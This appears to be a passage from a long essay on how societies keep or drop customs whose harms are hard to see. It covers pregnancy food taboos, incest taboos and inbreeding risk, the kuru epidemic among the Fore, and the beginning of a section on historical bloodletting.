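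As in Fiji, the rules came mostly from the family. Women learned to avoid 76 percent of the foods from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, and only about 1 percent from doctors and health workers, although they often named the latter as people they went to for advice. If medical staff are the local equivalent of Fiji's wise women, as Placek and colleagues suggest, their prestige had little influence on the taboos.

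Only three of the 102 women knew anyone who had had a bad pregnancy outcome after eating a particular food. The researchers recorded what women feared but didn't test whether the fruit was dangerous, and some of it may be. But papaya doesn't routinely make adults ill within hours, so women have no obvious way to tell a dangerous fruit from a harmless one. Miscarriages also happen whatever women eat, and a family that loses a pregnancy can easily blame the last unusual meal.

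An earlier study in the neighbouring state of Tamil Nadu also found that taboos matched known dangers poorly. Washington State University's *Food Fears* reports that women there advised against nutritious fruit but generally accepted meat and vegetables known to carry germs. They kept to their taboos even when food was scarce.

### When taboos leave mothers short of food

Near Mysore, almost a third of the women were going hungry. The farmers avoided about four foods each, while the Jenu Kurubas, for whom food was much scarcer, avoided only about one. Poorer women may be less able to give up foods, or the two groups may just have different customs. In the Congo basin, food taboos cut some people's calories by as much as 9 percent, and pregnant women were among those who lost the most, according to research by Aunger that Placek and colleagues cite.

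SciDev.Net's *food taboos causing malnutrition in pregnant women* reports that about one in five pregnant women in Ethiopia eat too little because of taboos. They fear that certain foods will deform the baby or make it too big. The second fear is easy to understand where a woman in a difficult labour may be far from a surgeon. Villagers remember a terrible birth, but few would connect a sickly child with what its mother didn't eat, so women may accept the slower, less obvious danger to avoid the visible one.

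*What stops us from eating* found similar fears in Punjab, Pakistan, where worries about a difficult delivery and beliefs about different kinds of food keep some pregnant women from eating a balanced diet. Family rules there can also be sensible. One mother craved baked clay late in her pregnancy and ate it in secret, even though her mother-in-law had forbidden it. What women say they avoid may therefore differ from what they eat.

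Nobody seems to have counted how many of the world's pregnancy taboos protect mothers or children. The existing studies are a poor basis for a guess because of where they were done. The Henrichs suspected ciguatera on Yasawa before they began because people there ate so much reef fish, and nutrition researchers tend to work where mothers are underfed. Of the places described here, Yasawa is the only one where researchers have matched most of the forbidden foods to a known poison, and even there more than a third of pregnant women also gave up octopus.

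## Incest taboos and inbreeding

Children of close relatives die young more often than other children and have more health problems, an effect geneticists call inbreeding depression. This harm is harder to connect to its cause than the illness a woman in Fiji feels after eating a toxic fish, because the parents feel nothing unusual themselves and unrelated couples lose children too. Even so, societies almost everywhere forbid marriage between brothers and sisters. Copying other people may be only part of the reason, because people may also inherit a tendency to find those they grew up with unattractive.

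### How relatedness affects survival

A person has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A recessive allele, or version of a gene, takes effect only in someone who has two copies of it, so a harmful one can pass down a family unnoticed for generations. Unrelated parents rarely carry the same harmful allele, but related parents may both have inherited it from the same ancestor, and both may pass it on to their child.

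The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the chance that a child's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in a shared ancestor. Suppose the child's parents are brother and sister. The siblings' parents had four copies of the gene between them. For one of these to reach the child from both sides, it must pass to the brother, to the sister, and from each of them to the child. Each of these four steps has a chance of 1/2, so the chance for each copy is 1/16. There are four copies, so F is 4/16, or 1/4. First cousins are each one generation further from the shared ancestors than siblings are, which adds two steps and lowers the chance for each copy to 1/64. F for their children is therefore 4/64, or 1/16.

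Geneticists use a simple formula to relate F to a child's chance of survival:

survival = exp(−A − BF)

A covers deaths unrelated to inbreeding. B measures how many harmful recessive alleles people carry, counted in "lethal equivalents" per single set of genes. One lethal equivalent is an allele that always kills a child who has two copies, or two alleles that each kill half of such children. If B is 0.7, inbreeding lowers survival by about 4 percent for first cousins' children and 16 percent for siblings' children.

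The value of 0.7 for B comes from *The costs of human inbreeding and their implications for variations* (Bittles and Neel, 1994), which pooled 38 samples. On average, deaths were 4.4 percentage points higher among first cousins' children, and sixteen times 4.4 percent is about 0.7. The spread was about as large as the average, at plus or minus 4.6 points. *Do consanguineous parents of a child affected by an autosomal recessive disease* cites a later estimate of 3.5 percent, which puts B at 0.56 and the loss for siblings' children at 13 percent.

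Both estimates compare cousin couples with other couples, but the two groups may also differ in wealth and education. *Genetic and reproductive consequences of consanguineous marriage in Bangladesh* (Anwar, Mourosi and colleagues, 2020) found that 16.6 percent of children under five died in families with related parents, compared with 5.8 percent in other families. That gap is more than twice the usual estimate, and poverty may explain some of it.

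Gao, Waggoner and colleagues (2015), in *An Estimate of the Average Number of Recessive Lethal Mutations*, avoided this problem by studying the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that owns its property in common. They simulated how alleles passed down a family tree that began with 64 founders. If a founder carried a lethal recessive allele, it had about an 8 percent chance of causing disease in someone born after 1950. Three such diseases had appeared, so the founders probably carried about 37 of these alleles, or 0.29 per set of genes. That would reduce the survival of first cousins' children by about 1.8 percent. The figure leaves out alleles that kill only some of the children who inherit two copies, so it is reasonably consistent with a B of 0.56 to 0.7.

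Direct evidence on closer relatives suggests greater harm than the formula predicts. PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* summarises a 1967 study of 18 children whose parents were brother and sister or father and daughter. Within six months, six had died or had major defects, compared with one child in a comparison group whose mothers were similar in age, intelligence and income. Eighteen children are too few for a precise estimate, but applying the cousin figures to siblings may understate the danger.

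### What a village could notice

Suppose that 30 percent of children die young for reasons unrelated to inbreeding, a plausible figure before modern medicine. With B at 0.7, the formula gives these death rates:

| Parents | F | Children who die young | Children needed per group to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 30% | |
| First cousins | 1/16 | 33% | about 3,800 |
| Siblings | 1/4 | 41% | about 280 |

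The last column assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. A village with ten births a year, half of them to first cousins, would need about 760 years to produce enough children, so nobody living there could see the effect. The difference is much easier to detect for children of sibling couples, but hardly any village would have 280 of them to compare.

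The deaths also cluster in a few families. Most cousin couples don't share a lethal allele, and their children are no more likely to die than anyone else's. Couples who do share one lose a quarter of their children to it on average. So neighbours would see many healthy cousin families and an occasional very unlucky one, which they could easily blame on a curse.

Scientists have had trouble detecting the effect too. Haldane and Jayakar describe 16 early results on inbreeding and child deaths. In five of them, inbreeding appeared to reduce deaths, though none of those five results was statistically significant.

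Imitating successful families might even spread cousin marriage. *Consanguinity and reproductive health among Arabs* reports that related couples have more births, which can offset the extra deaths among their children and leave them with as many living children as other couples. According to Scientific American, women born in Iceland between 1800 and 1824 who had children with a third cousin had an average of 4.04, compared with 3.34 for women whose partners were eighth cousins or more distant. Third cousins are too distantly related for inbreeding to do much harm, but people who copied the parents of the largest families would have no reason to avoid marrying closer relatives.

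### Westermarck and his opponents

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. He thought natural selection had produced this aversion, because ancestors who avoided inbreeding left more surviving descendants. This can happen without anyone noticing the harm, just as genetic resistance to kuru can spread without anyone understanding the disease. Selection acts across a whole species for thousands of generations, so it can respond to differences far too small for people in one village to notice.

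In Westermarck's account, the immediate cue for sexual indifference or aversion is growing up together. This usually goes along with kinship, as bitterness usually goes along with cyanide, but either cue can mislead. Researchers now call this indifference or aversion the Westermarck effect.

Sigmund Freud thought that a child's first sexual wishes are for members of its own family, and that the disgust people express at incest hides a repressed attraction. The anthropologist James Frazer argued that laws forbid only what people are inclined to do. Nobody needs a law against putting a hand in the fire, so a strict taboo on incest suggested to him that people want to commit it.

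Claude Lévi-Strauss and other anthropologists looked for social benefits instead. A family that can't marry its daughters to its sons has to marry them into other families, and so gains allies. Others argued that the taboo prevents sexual rivalry from breaking up the household. People can notice both benefits within a few years, so they might keep the taboo without knowing anything about the health of inbred children, much as people kept up the long preparation of cassava partly because it made better bread.

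*Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) reports that few scholars still accepted Westermarck's idea by 1920, and that the idea regained support from the late 1960s, mainly because of evidence from Taiwan and Israel.

### Arranged marriages in Taiwan

Until the mid-twentieth century, many Chinese families adopted a baby girl, raised her with their son, and later married the two. In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf calls these minor marriages. In a major marriage, the couple usually met on their wedding day. Wolf used household registers kept by Taiwan's Japanese colonial government to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages of both kinds.

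Women adopted early by their future husband's family had 40 percent fewer children than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also asked relatives and neighbours whether each of 551 women had had sex outside marriage. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have done so.

The younger the girl was on arrival, the fewer children she later had. Women who arrived before their first birthday had 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage. The rate was 229 for those who arrived at three and about 265 for those who arrived at nine or ten.

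Adoption itself might explain some of this. Critics have suggested that the girls suffered from losing their own families, or resented a foster brother whom the parents treated better. Minor marriages also had lower status. Wolf's best reply comes from the roughly 5 percent of minor marriages in which the girl arrived before her husband was born. These wives had few children whether they had joined the family as babies or at four or five. Fertility apparently depended on the younger partner's age when the two met, which fits the Westermarck effect better than harm from adoption. But there were few such marriages, and the rates are erratic.

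When the husband was the older partner, his age when the couple first met made little difference so long as he was under eight, which suggests that the aversion was mainly his wife's. But wives in these families had so little power that Wolf doubts they could have kept their husbands away or obtained a divorce on their own. He concludes that the husbands must have felt the aversion too, but he can't explain why their own age had so little effect on it.

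The anthropologist Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village where some men married a daughter of their father's brother. These cousins often grew up almost like siblings. Shor and Simchai report that these couples had 23 percent fewer children than other couples and divorced at four times the rate. Cousin couples often have more children than other couples, so kinship alone is an unlikely explanation.

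### The kibbutz dispute

On Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, unrelated children of about the same age lived and learned together in peer groups. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages among people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* reports that eight of these 14 couples were first grouped together after the age of six, and 12 after the age of three.

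It is hard to tell whether fourteen is unusually few without an estimate of how many such marriages to expect. Suppose, for illustration, that each person could have married any of 1,500 people, eight of them from the same peer group. Chance alone would produce about 16 such marriages in 3,000. The expected number is probably higher, since people tend to marry someone they know, but it isn't clear how much higher.

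Marriage is also an indirect measure of desire. Shor and Simchai interviewed people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found that attraction to members of their own group was common and aversion was rare. The researchers think people avoided acting on this attraction because a failed romance could split a small group that nobody had chosen to join. They also found that people from close-knit groups were less attracted to one another.

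Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell replied that these findings support Westermarck and show more clearly how the effect works. Shor and Simchai (2012) answered that their critics had misread them. Part of the disagreement is about how strong the effect has to be. Westermarck wrote of an aversion, and the interviews are good evidence against a strong one among kibbutz peers. But even a mild loss of interest would make inbreeding less common. The Taiwanese couples fit this weaker effect, since they had fewer children but still had some.

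### How people recognise siblings

Living together can't be the only cue to kinship, because an older child may be half grown when a sister is born. According to *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, the psychologist Debra Lieberman and her colleagues have proposed that seeing one's mother care for a newborn is another cue. They also suggest that people may notice physical resemblance. A younger child never saw an older sibling as a newborn, so would have to rely more on the years they spent together.

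Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides found that people who had lived longer with a sibling had a stronger aversion to incest. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* only partly supports this finding. In that study, years of living with a sibling of the same sex affected people's disgust and moral judgement, but years with a sibling of the other sex did not, even though a mechanism for preventing inbreeding should depend most on siblings of the other sex. The study was too small to settle this, and answers to a questionnaire about incest may reflect what people have learned to say.

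### What culture adds

The anthropologist William Durham separates two claims that Westermarck treated as one: that growing up together reduces attraction, and that this reduced attraction produced the taboo. Wolf's evidence bears only on the first. A man's lack of attraction to his own sister doesn't explain why he would punish other men for marrying theirs.

The philosopher Cofnas discusses two gaps between the feeling and the incest taboo. The feeling is a lack of sexual interest in people one grew up with, but the taboo forbids sex with kin, including a sister raised elsewhere. The feeling is also private, and something has to turn it into a moral law for everyone. Cofnas concludes that biology constrains the cultural evolution of morality less tightly than some philosophers and evolutionary psychologists believe.

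Many marriage rules match the genetic danger poorly. Some societies forbid a man to marry his father's brother's daughter but encourage him to marry his mother's brother's daughter, although the children of either marriage would have the same inbreeding coefficient, 1/16. Other rules forbid marriage to in-laws or to any member of a large clan, however distant the blood relationship. Alliances, property and peace within the family explain such rules better than children's health does.

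Cousin marriage is widespread. About one in eight people live in countries where more than 20 percent of marriages are between relatives, according to *Changing patterns in marriage choice and related health risk*. The Westermarck effect would do little to prevent these marriages unless the cousins had grown up together. Marrying a cousin may also keep property together and may join families that already know each other, and parents can see those advantages at the wedding.

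People in some societies say that incest produces sickly or deformed children, and Durham collected such beliefs from around the world. These beliefs may come from experience, since people would remember a serious defect in a child born to a brother and sister. But people may also invent frightening consequences for something they already condemn, as some Fijians seem to have done with the fish taboos. A belief that incest harms children is therefore weak evidence that anyone discovered the harm by observing it.

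### Brothers and sisters in Roman Egypt

Egypt under Roman rule is the best-documented exception to the taboo. Officials took a census every 14 years for tax purposes, and some of the returns survive on papyrus. In *Brother–Sister Marriage in Roman Egypt*, Scheidel (1997) counted 102 marriages in one district, of which 20 were between full siblings and four between half siblings. All of them date from the second century AD.

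Scheidel estimates that 25 to 30 percent of marriages in Arsinoe, the district's main city, were between siblings. Only about 40 percent of couples would have had both a son and a daughter who lived to marry, and Egyptians preferred the husband to be older. So a large share of the families who could arrange such a marriage apparently did.

*'Brother-Sister' Marriage in Roman Egypt* (Huebner 2010) argues that one spouse in these marriages was usually adopted. *Incest or Adoption?* (Remijsen and Clarysse 2010) replies that ancient writers thought Egyptians married their real sisters, and that the sizes of the households and the names in them do not fit widespread adoption. Scheidel also notes that some census returns describe a couple as having the same father and mother.

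If the couples were full siblings, custom overcame whatever aversion they felt. Sibling couples had some of the largest families in the Egyptian census, whereas in Taiwan couples raised together had fewer children. The Egyptian sample is small, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong Westermarck effect.

Using a B of 0.7, Scheidel calculates that 60.2 percent of siblings' children would have died by the age of ten, compared with 52.6 percent of other children. To keep the population steady, a woman married to her brother would have needed 7.2 births instead of six. Yet no surviving ancient source mentions any harm. Because so many children died of other causes, a statistician would need about 660 children in each group to detect the difference. Arsinoe probably had enough siblings' children, since Scheidel estimates that between 1,400 and 2,250 of its couples were full siblings, but officials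 recorded these households for tax purposes rather than to study child deaths.

Generations of inbreeding may have reduced the harm, because children who die from a recessive allele don't pass it on. But few families could have kept up sibling marriage for many generations, and each outside marriage would have brought in new harmful alleles. Sibling marriage seems to have declined in the third century. Scheidel raises the possibility that accumulated ill health contributed, but calls this speculation.

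### Cousin marriage in Bradford and the law

Modern medicine has made the harm of cousin marriage easier to detect, partly because so few children now die of other causes. If only 1 percent of children with unrelated parents died, and inbreeding still cut survival by 4.3 percent, a researcher would need about 260 children in each group to detect the difference, rather than 3,800.

The Born in Bradford study, in the north of England, recruited pregnant women between 2007 and 2010. *Mortality, morbidity and educational outcomes in children of consanguineous parents* (Small, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) followed 13,727 of their children to the age of ten through medical and school records. Among those whose parents' relationship was known, about 18 percent had parents who were first cousins, most of them of Pakistani heritage.

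The odds of dying by age ten were 2.8 times as high for first cousins' children as for children of unrelated parents. In Small and colleagues' model, the risks were 1.28 and 0.21 percent, respectively. These figures imply a ratio larger than 2.8, so they are best read as rough estimates. Either way, the difference is about one percentage point or less, well below the historical 4.4 points, probably because hospitals now save many children who would once have died.

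Survivors had more health problems too. Compared with children of unrelated parents, first cousins' children had 2.2 times as many outpatient hospital appointments, and 2.3 percent were diagnosed with learning difficulties, against 1.0 percent. The results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for poverty, an obvious alternative explanation in Bradford, using mothers' education and whether the family received means-tested benefits.

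Even there, a parent could easily miss the pattern. An earlier study of the cohort found 386 babies with a congenital anomaly, and 201 of them had unrelated parents. Someone who knew a few of these families would find that about half the affected children had unrelated parents. Marriage between relatives has nonetheless become much less common in Bradford since the study began.

DNA can also reveal closer inbreeding. Yengo, Wray and Visscher searched the genomes of about 450,000 people for long stretches where the two copies of their DNA were identical (*Extreme inbreeding in a European ancestry sample from the contemporary UK population*, 2019). In about one person in 3,652, these stretches made up more than a tenth of the genome. These people were below average on seven traits, including height and cognitive ability.

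Better statistics haven't settled what the law on cousin marriage should be. *It's Ok, We're Not Cousins by Blood* describes how experts convened by American genetic counsellors reviewed the risks, including the same 4.4 percent excess mortality. They judged the danger smaller than most people assumed and found no good scientific basis for North American laws against cousin marriage, which legislators had passed without good data.

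Other governments have moved towards prohibition. Norway banned cousin marriage in 2024. Britain's justice ministry has acknowledged "serious concerns" about the practice (The Telegraph, *Labour opens door to banning cousin marriage*, 2026). Indian law forbids marriage between close relatives except where custom allows it (Arul, *Close-Relative Marriages Raise Questions of Liberty, Law and Genetic Risk*, 2026). In November 2026 India's Supreme Court raised the health risks and urged the government to consider a law (Roy, *Supreme Court flags health risks of marriages between close relatives*). The judges said that they could not themselves regulate such marriages (The New Indian Express, *SC asks Centre to respond on bringing in law on marriages*, 2026).

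## Kuru among the Fore

Kuru was a fatal brain disease among the Fore, a people of the Eastern Highlands of Papua New Guinea, and the neighbours they intermarried with. It lasted only about a century, so natural selection had much less time to respond to it than to inbreeding, which has harmed children for as long as close relatives have had them. People caught kuru by eating dead relatives at funerals, which they did out of love. The disease usually took years to appear, and the Fore blamed it on sorcery.

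Kuru began with headaches and aching joints, followed by unsteadiness and tremor. *A clinical study of kuru patients with long incubation periods* (Collinge, Whitfield and colleagues, 2008) reports that patients could no longer walk without support after about eight months. Two or three months later they could not sit up, and then they lost the ability to swallow. No patient with established symptoms recovered. They died about a year after falling ill, many with clear minds until near the end.

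The cause was a prion, a misfolded form of a protein that everyone has in the brain. Prions make normal copies of the protein misfold too. Prions can also arise by chance, causing Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD) in one or two people per million worldwide each year. Kuru probably began when one such person died in the early twentieth century and relatives ate the body. Laboratory tests support this, because the prions in kuru patients look the same as those in chance cases of CJD.

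Alpers (2008), in *The epidemiology of kuru*, writes that many communities outside the affected region ate their dead and never had kuru, so the custom was not dangerous in itself. The region had about 40,000 people, and at the worldwide rate it would have had a chance case of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) every 12 to 25 years. The true rate was probably lower, since CJD mainly affects older people and few people there lived past fifty. A community could keep the custom for generations before it became deadly when people ate someone who had CJD.

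### Who ate the dead

The Fore believed that a person had five souls, which relatives had to help on their way to the land of the dead. One soul, the *kwela*, could harm the family while the flesh decayed. *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2008) describes the belief that women who ate the body kept the *kwela* safely inside themselves. People also thought it better for a body to be eaten by loving relatives than by worms and maggots. The women tried to eat the whole body, including the brain and the crushed bones, so that the dead person could become an ancestor.

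Men feared that a corpse would pollute them. In the South Fore they rarely ate human flesh, and they did not eat the brain, which contained most of the prions. Small children lived with their mothers and ate what they were given. Some parents believed that eating brain would stunt a child's growth and others believed it would help, but children between three and six often demanded it and got it. Boys stopped taking part when they moved to the men's house, between the ages of six and ten.

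These habits explain who fell ill. Between 1957 and 1959, 60 percent of patients were women and only 2 percent were men. The rest were children and adolescents of both sexes.

Lindenbaum (2008), in *Understanding kuru*, reports that the Fore did not eat people who had died of dysentery or leprosy, and did not eat the gall bladder of other corpses because it was too bitter. They may have learned to avoid victims of dysentery by seeing mourners fall ill soon after eating them, although nobody recorded how the rule began. They had no objection to eating people who had died of kuru.

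### The course of the epidemic

The anthropologists Shirley Lindenbaum and Robert Glasse lived among the South Fore in the early 1960s and walked from village to village asking about the first cases. People traced kuru to Uwami, a village of the neighbouring Keiagana, around the start of the century. It reached the Fore by about 1920, the central South Fore by about 1930, and some southern villages only in the 1940s. Lindenbaum and Glasse thought the South Fore had begun eating their dead only around 1890 or 1900, but the anthropologist Jerome Whitfield has evidence that the custom went back six generations.

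Researchers recorded more than 2,700 cases after they began work in 1957, over 60 percent of them in the South Fore. More than 1,000 people died in the first five years. Mathews (2008) estimates in *The changing face of kuru* that the epidemic killed about a quarter of the South Fore's female population in the 1950s and 1960s. By 1962 there were 1.64 males for every female. In Wanitabe, where Lindenbaum and Glasse lived, 63 of 125 men had no living wife and 10 had never married.

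Transmission stopped between about 1957 and 1960, and no recorded patient was born after 1959. But people who had eaten infected flesh as children kept falling ill for decades. The last known case was in 2009, and some of the last patients had carried the infection for more than fifty years.

### What a villager could see

In the 1960s Mathews, then a young doctor, asked families who had eaten whom. The table shows their answers for eight women in one village.

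| Year of death | Whose body had probably infected her | Years between the funeral and her death |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Unknown | |
| 1945 | The woman who died in 1940 | 5 |
| 1946 | Unknown | |
| 1950 | The woman who died in 1946 | 4 |
| 1952 | The woman who died in 1940 | 12 |
| 1954 | The woman who died in 1940 | 14 |
| 1955 | The woman who died in 1946 | 9 |
| 1956 | The woman who died in 1940 | 16 |

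Four years after the 1940 funeral, all the women in the table who had eaten the body were still alive. Their deaths were then spread over more than a decade, and by that time they had probably attended many other funerals. The record stops before the slowest cases appeared, so the real delays were often longer than the recorded ones. Alpers puts the average delay at about 12 years.

Nearly all Fore women took part in the feasts, so villagers also had almost nobody to compare them with. The visible difference was between women and men, but they also slept in separate houses, did different work and followed different food rules. One road contractor in the area thought women and children caught kuru from the spiders and frogs that men left for them to eat. He was wrong about the food, but researchers later reached the right answer by similar reasoning.

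### Why the Fore blamed sorcery

Given what they could see, the Fore had good reason to suspect sorcery. A new disease was killing women, often soon after they had given birth, while most men stayed healthy. It killed some members of a household but not others. The Fore attributed other illnesses to spirits, ghosts or angry neighbours, but a family could often relieve those by paying compensation, while nothing relieved kuru.

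The Fore also used sorcery to explain how the disease spread. They said that men in one village after another had bought the secret of kuru sorcery, beginning at Uwami in the north and ending at Purosa in the south. The disease had taken the same route, and the Fore were right that something had passed from village to village, though it was not sorcery.

The Fore worked hard to stop kuru. They used divination to look for the sorcerers they blamed for it, which sometimes turned suspicion on close relatives. In 1961 more than 70 patients travelled to the neighbouring Gimi, where a healer bled them and gave them medicinal bark and leaves. Some claimed dramatic improvement, but early symptoms can come and go for a long time, which may have made the treatment seem to work. By that December, about 65 of the patients were dead, according to a journal entry that Lindenbaum quotes in *An annotated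 history of kuru*.

Between November 1962 and March 1963, the Fore held public meetings to denounce the sorcerers. Local leaders proposed asking the Australian government officer to take all the men away to a remote place. After some time the men would return and see whether kuru had finished. The plan was never carried out. It would have tested the sorcery theory, although women infected years earlier would have kept dying even with the men away.

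Outsiders with medical training did little better at first. In 1955 the doctor Vincent Zigas provisionally diagnosed a patient with acute hysteria. By 1961 most medical investigators favoured a genetic explanation, and one proposal was that kuru came from a single gene, dominant in women and recessive in men. The government considered quarantining Fore men to stop the supposed gene from spreading.

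Lindenbaum and Glasse had come to collect family trees in support of the genetic theory, but their findings counted against it. Many patients whom the Fore called close kin were not blood relatives, because families readily adopted children and took in newcomers. The disease also seemed too recent to fit the theory, since a gene that killed so many people before they could have children should not have become common in a few decades.

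### Neighbours who stopped eating kuru victims

Some neighbouring peoples decided, without outside help, that kuru was contagious and stopped eating its victims. *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2017), which draws on interviews with 185 people from across the region, reports that the Keiagana, Kanite, Kamano and several other groups did so soon after eating the first people who died of the disease. People in the northern part of the North Fore later stopped too, while the South Fore continued.

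The epidemic faded among the groups that stopped eating kuru victims. Nobody north of a line across the middle of the region has died of kuru since 1985, but the last death to the south came 24 years later. Whitfield and colleagues think the decision to stop was the main reason.

Other differences probably helped. In most neighbouring groups only older women ate the brain and organs, and children were not allowed to. Government patrols and missions also reached the north several years earlier. The interviews took place between 1996 and 2010, so people were recalling their childhoods and may already have heard the scientific explanation.

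Even so, this is good evidence that people can sometimes guard against a slow harm by reasoning about it. They only had to suspect that the disease could pass from a corpse to the people who ate it, as the Fore may have suspected of dysentery. They could do that without knowing how long the disease took to develop. Acting on the suspicion was also fairly easy, since people in the region already buried some of their dead.

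### An accidental remedy

Australian patrols entered the northernmost affected areas in 1947, and a Lutheran mission opened among the Keiagana in 1949. Officials treated eating the dead as a crime, and missionaries called it a sin. The South Fore kept up the custom in secret until the mid-1950s, then gradually gave it up after a new road brought the government closer.

None of the people involved knew they were ending an epidemic. Mathews writes that research had "almost no role" in stopping kuru, because transmission had mostly ended by the time the research programme began in 1957.

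More than 1,000 people died of kuru in the five years after most of the feasts had stopped, so anyone who had suspected the feasts could reasonably have decided that giving them up made no difference. The benefit appeared only among young children, who were no longer falling ill, and it took years to become clear. According to Mathews, most Fore still believed in 2008 that sorcery had caused kuru.

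### How researchers found the cause

In 1959 the veterinary pathologist William Hadlow noticed that the brains of kuru patients looked like those of sheep with scrapie, an infectious disease that takes a long time to develop. The American virologist Carleton Gajdusek and his colleagues then injected brain tissue from kuru patients into the brains of chimpanzees. In May 1965, 20 months after her injection, one of them, Georgette, developed kuru.

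This showed that kuru was infectious, but not how people caught it. Lindenbaum and Glasse already suspected cannibalism. In 1963 the neurologist Richard Hornabrook had asked them what women and children did that men did not, and they answered that women and children ate the dead.

The patients' ages provided the strongest evidence. In 1964 Alpers compared deaths from 1957–1959 with deaths from 1961–1963 and found that kuru had almost disappeared among the youngest children. After that, the youngest patients were older each year. Children had stopped catching the disease in the 1950s, when the feasts ended. Mothers with kuru had continued to bear and breastfeed children who stayed healthy, so the disease did not pass through pregnancy or milk.

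Other things had changed in the 1950s too, but the feasts also explained why men rarely fell ill and why the disease spread through marriage. Gajdusek still doubted that eating was the main route. He thought the prions had entered through cuts, or when mourners rubbed brain tissue on their skin. Fore elders denied the rubbing, which they said would have been disrespectful. In 1980 his own laboratory infected spider monkeys by feeding them infected tissue.

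Gajdusek may have been misled partly by the people he asked. A colleague from his early patrols recalled that Fore men had sworn nobody ate the brain, but the researchers had not asked the women.

### A protective gene

Differences in *PRNP*, the gene for the prion protein, kept some people who ate infected flesh from falling ill. The gene specifies one of two amino acids, methionine or valine, at position 129 of the protein. People who inherit a different version from each parent are less likely to develop kuru, and those who do usually develop it later. Mead, Whitfield and colleagues (2009), in *A Novel Protective Prion Protein Variant that Colocalizes with Kuru Exposure*, found two matching versions in 36 of 48 kuru patients under twenty, but in only 36 of 125 elderly women who had survived in the more exposed villages.

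Mead and colleagues also found a rarer variant, G127V, that gives much stronger protection. About 8 percent of people in and around the Purosa valley, one of the worst-affected areas, carried one copy. None of the 152 kuru patients in the study had it. Carriers seem to have inherited it from a common ancestor who lived about ten generations earlier, so it was probably slightly older than the epidemic.

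Family histories support the finding. Only one of 36 parents of carriers had died of kuru, compared with 33 of 218 parents in other families from the same villages. At that rate, five or six of the 36 would have died. The numbers are small, but experiments on mice also support the finding. Mice with one copy of the variant resisted kuru, and mice with two resisted every prion disease tested, according to *Structural basis for the complete resistance of the human prion protein mutant*.

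Mead and colleagues conclude that kuru made the variant more common by killing people who lacked it. But such selection is slow. Suppose that in every generation kuru killed a quarter of the women without the variant before they had children, and killed nobody else. The share of the population carrying the variant would then take about 18 generations, or some 450 years, to rise from 8 percent to half. Selection was probably stronger in the worst-affected villages, but it would still have taken many generations to protect most people.

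### Whether selection among groups would have ended the custom

Groups that kept eating kuru victims lost many of their women, far more than groups that stopped. In time, the groups that kept the practice might have died out, lost their land to healthier neighbours, or copied those neighbours. But kuru had been among the Fore for only about 40 years when the feasts ended, and in some southern villages for less than 20. That is too short for much selection between groups, even with such heavy losses.

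Marriage would have slowed it further. Fore women usually moved to their husbands' villages, and the Fore welcomed immigrants who accepted local obligations. Quinn, Whitfield and colleagues (2024), in *Population structure and migration in the Eastern Highlands of Papua New Guinea*, used DNA to identify people whose ancestry differed from that of most of their village. In the areas with the most kuru, 79 percent of these migrants were women, compared with 60 percent of other residents. This suggests that women kept marrying into the worst-affected villages, though this gap was not clearly larger there than elsewhere. New wives helped shrinking villages survive, and they could also take part in the funeral feasts there.

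Groups did not reliably copy the safer custom from one another, either. Gimi, Keiagana and North Fore villages on the border with the South Fore followed South Fore funeral customs and continued to eat kuru victims. They apparently copied their nearest neighbours, although groups a little further away had much less kuru.

The idea that kuru was contagious had a better chance of ending the epidemic, because it had already spread to part of the North Fore and people could act on it without waiting for any group to die out. It might have reached the South Fore within another generation or two, but the patrols arrived first. Even if it had, it would have given people a reason to stop eating relatives who died of kuru, but not other relatives. Eating the others would have carried little risk from prions until the next chance case of CJD.

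## Two thousand years of bloodletting

Bloodletting remained one of the main treatments in Western medicine from ancient Greece to the nineteenth century, although it did most patients no good and weakened many of them. Doctors kept using it even though they could watch the results. Kuru took years to appear, but a patient who loses a litre of blood gets better or worse within days, and doctors who bled people saw far more cases than any Fore villager did.

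### The theory and the amounts

Greek doctors were drawing blood by the fifth century BC. Later doctors took most of their theory from Galen, a Greek physician in the Roman Empire. He believed health depended on a balance among four fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. He also thought the body made blood and used it up, so blood could stagnate or accumulate. In his view, a fever or a headache could be a sign of too much blood, and the remedy was to let some out. He adjusted the amount to the patient's age and constitution, the season and the weather. He also matched veins to organs, so a doctor would open a vein in the right hand for a diseased liver and in the left hand for a diseased spleen.

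Doctors argued about the details of bloodletting for centuries. According to Wellcome Collection, Pierre Brissot (1478–1522) started a fierce dispute over where to cut when he broke with tradition by bleeding patients on the same side as the illness. In 1628 William Harvey showed that blood circulates, which undermined Galen's theory. Doctors went on bleeding people for more than two hundred years, so something besides the theory must have helped keep the practice going.

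Doctors often took a great deal of blood. Many stopped only when the patient began to faint, which they considered a good sign. When George Washington had a throat infection in 1799, his doctors removed about 3.7 litres in ten hours, well over half the blood in an average man's body, and he died. In the early nineteenth century the Parisian doctor François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and doctors covered the skin over the affected organ with leeches. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*. Leeches frightened people less than a blade did, and *Reimagining bleeders* argues that they allowed doctors to bleed more women and children.

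Removing blood does help in a few diseases. People with haemochromatosis accumulate too much iron, and because red blood cells contain iron, doctors still treat them by regularly drawing blood. They do the same for polycythaemia, in which the body makes too many red cells. A doctor who bled everyone would occasionally have helped such a patient. But a few lucky successes can hardly explain why one British medical text recommended bleeding for acne, cholera, pneumonia and about a hundred other conditions.

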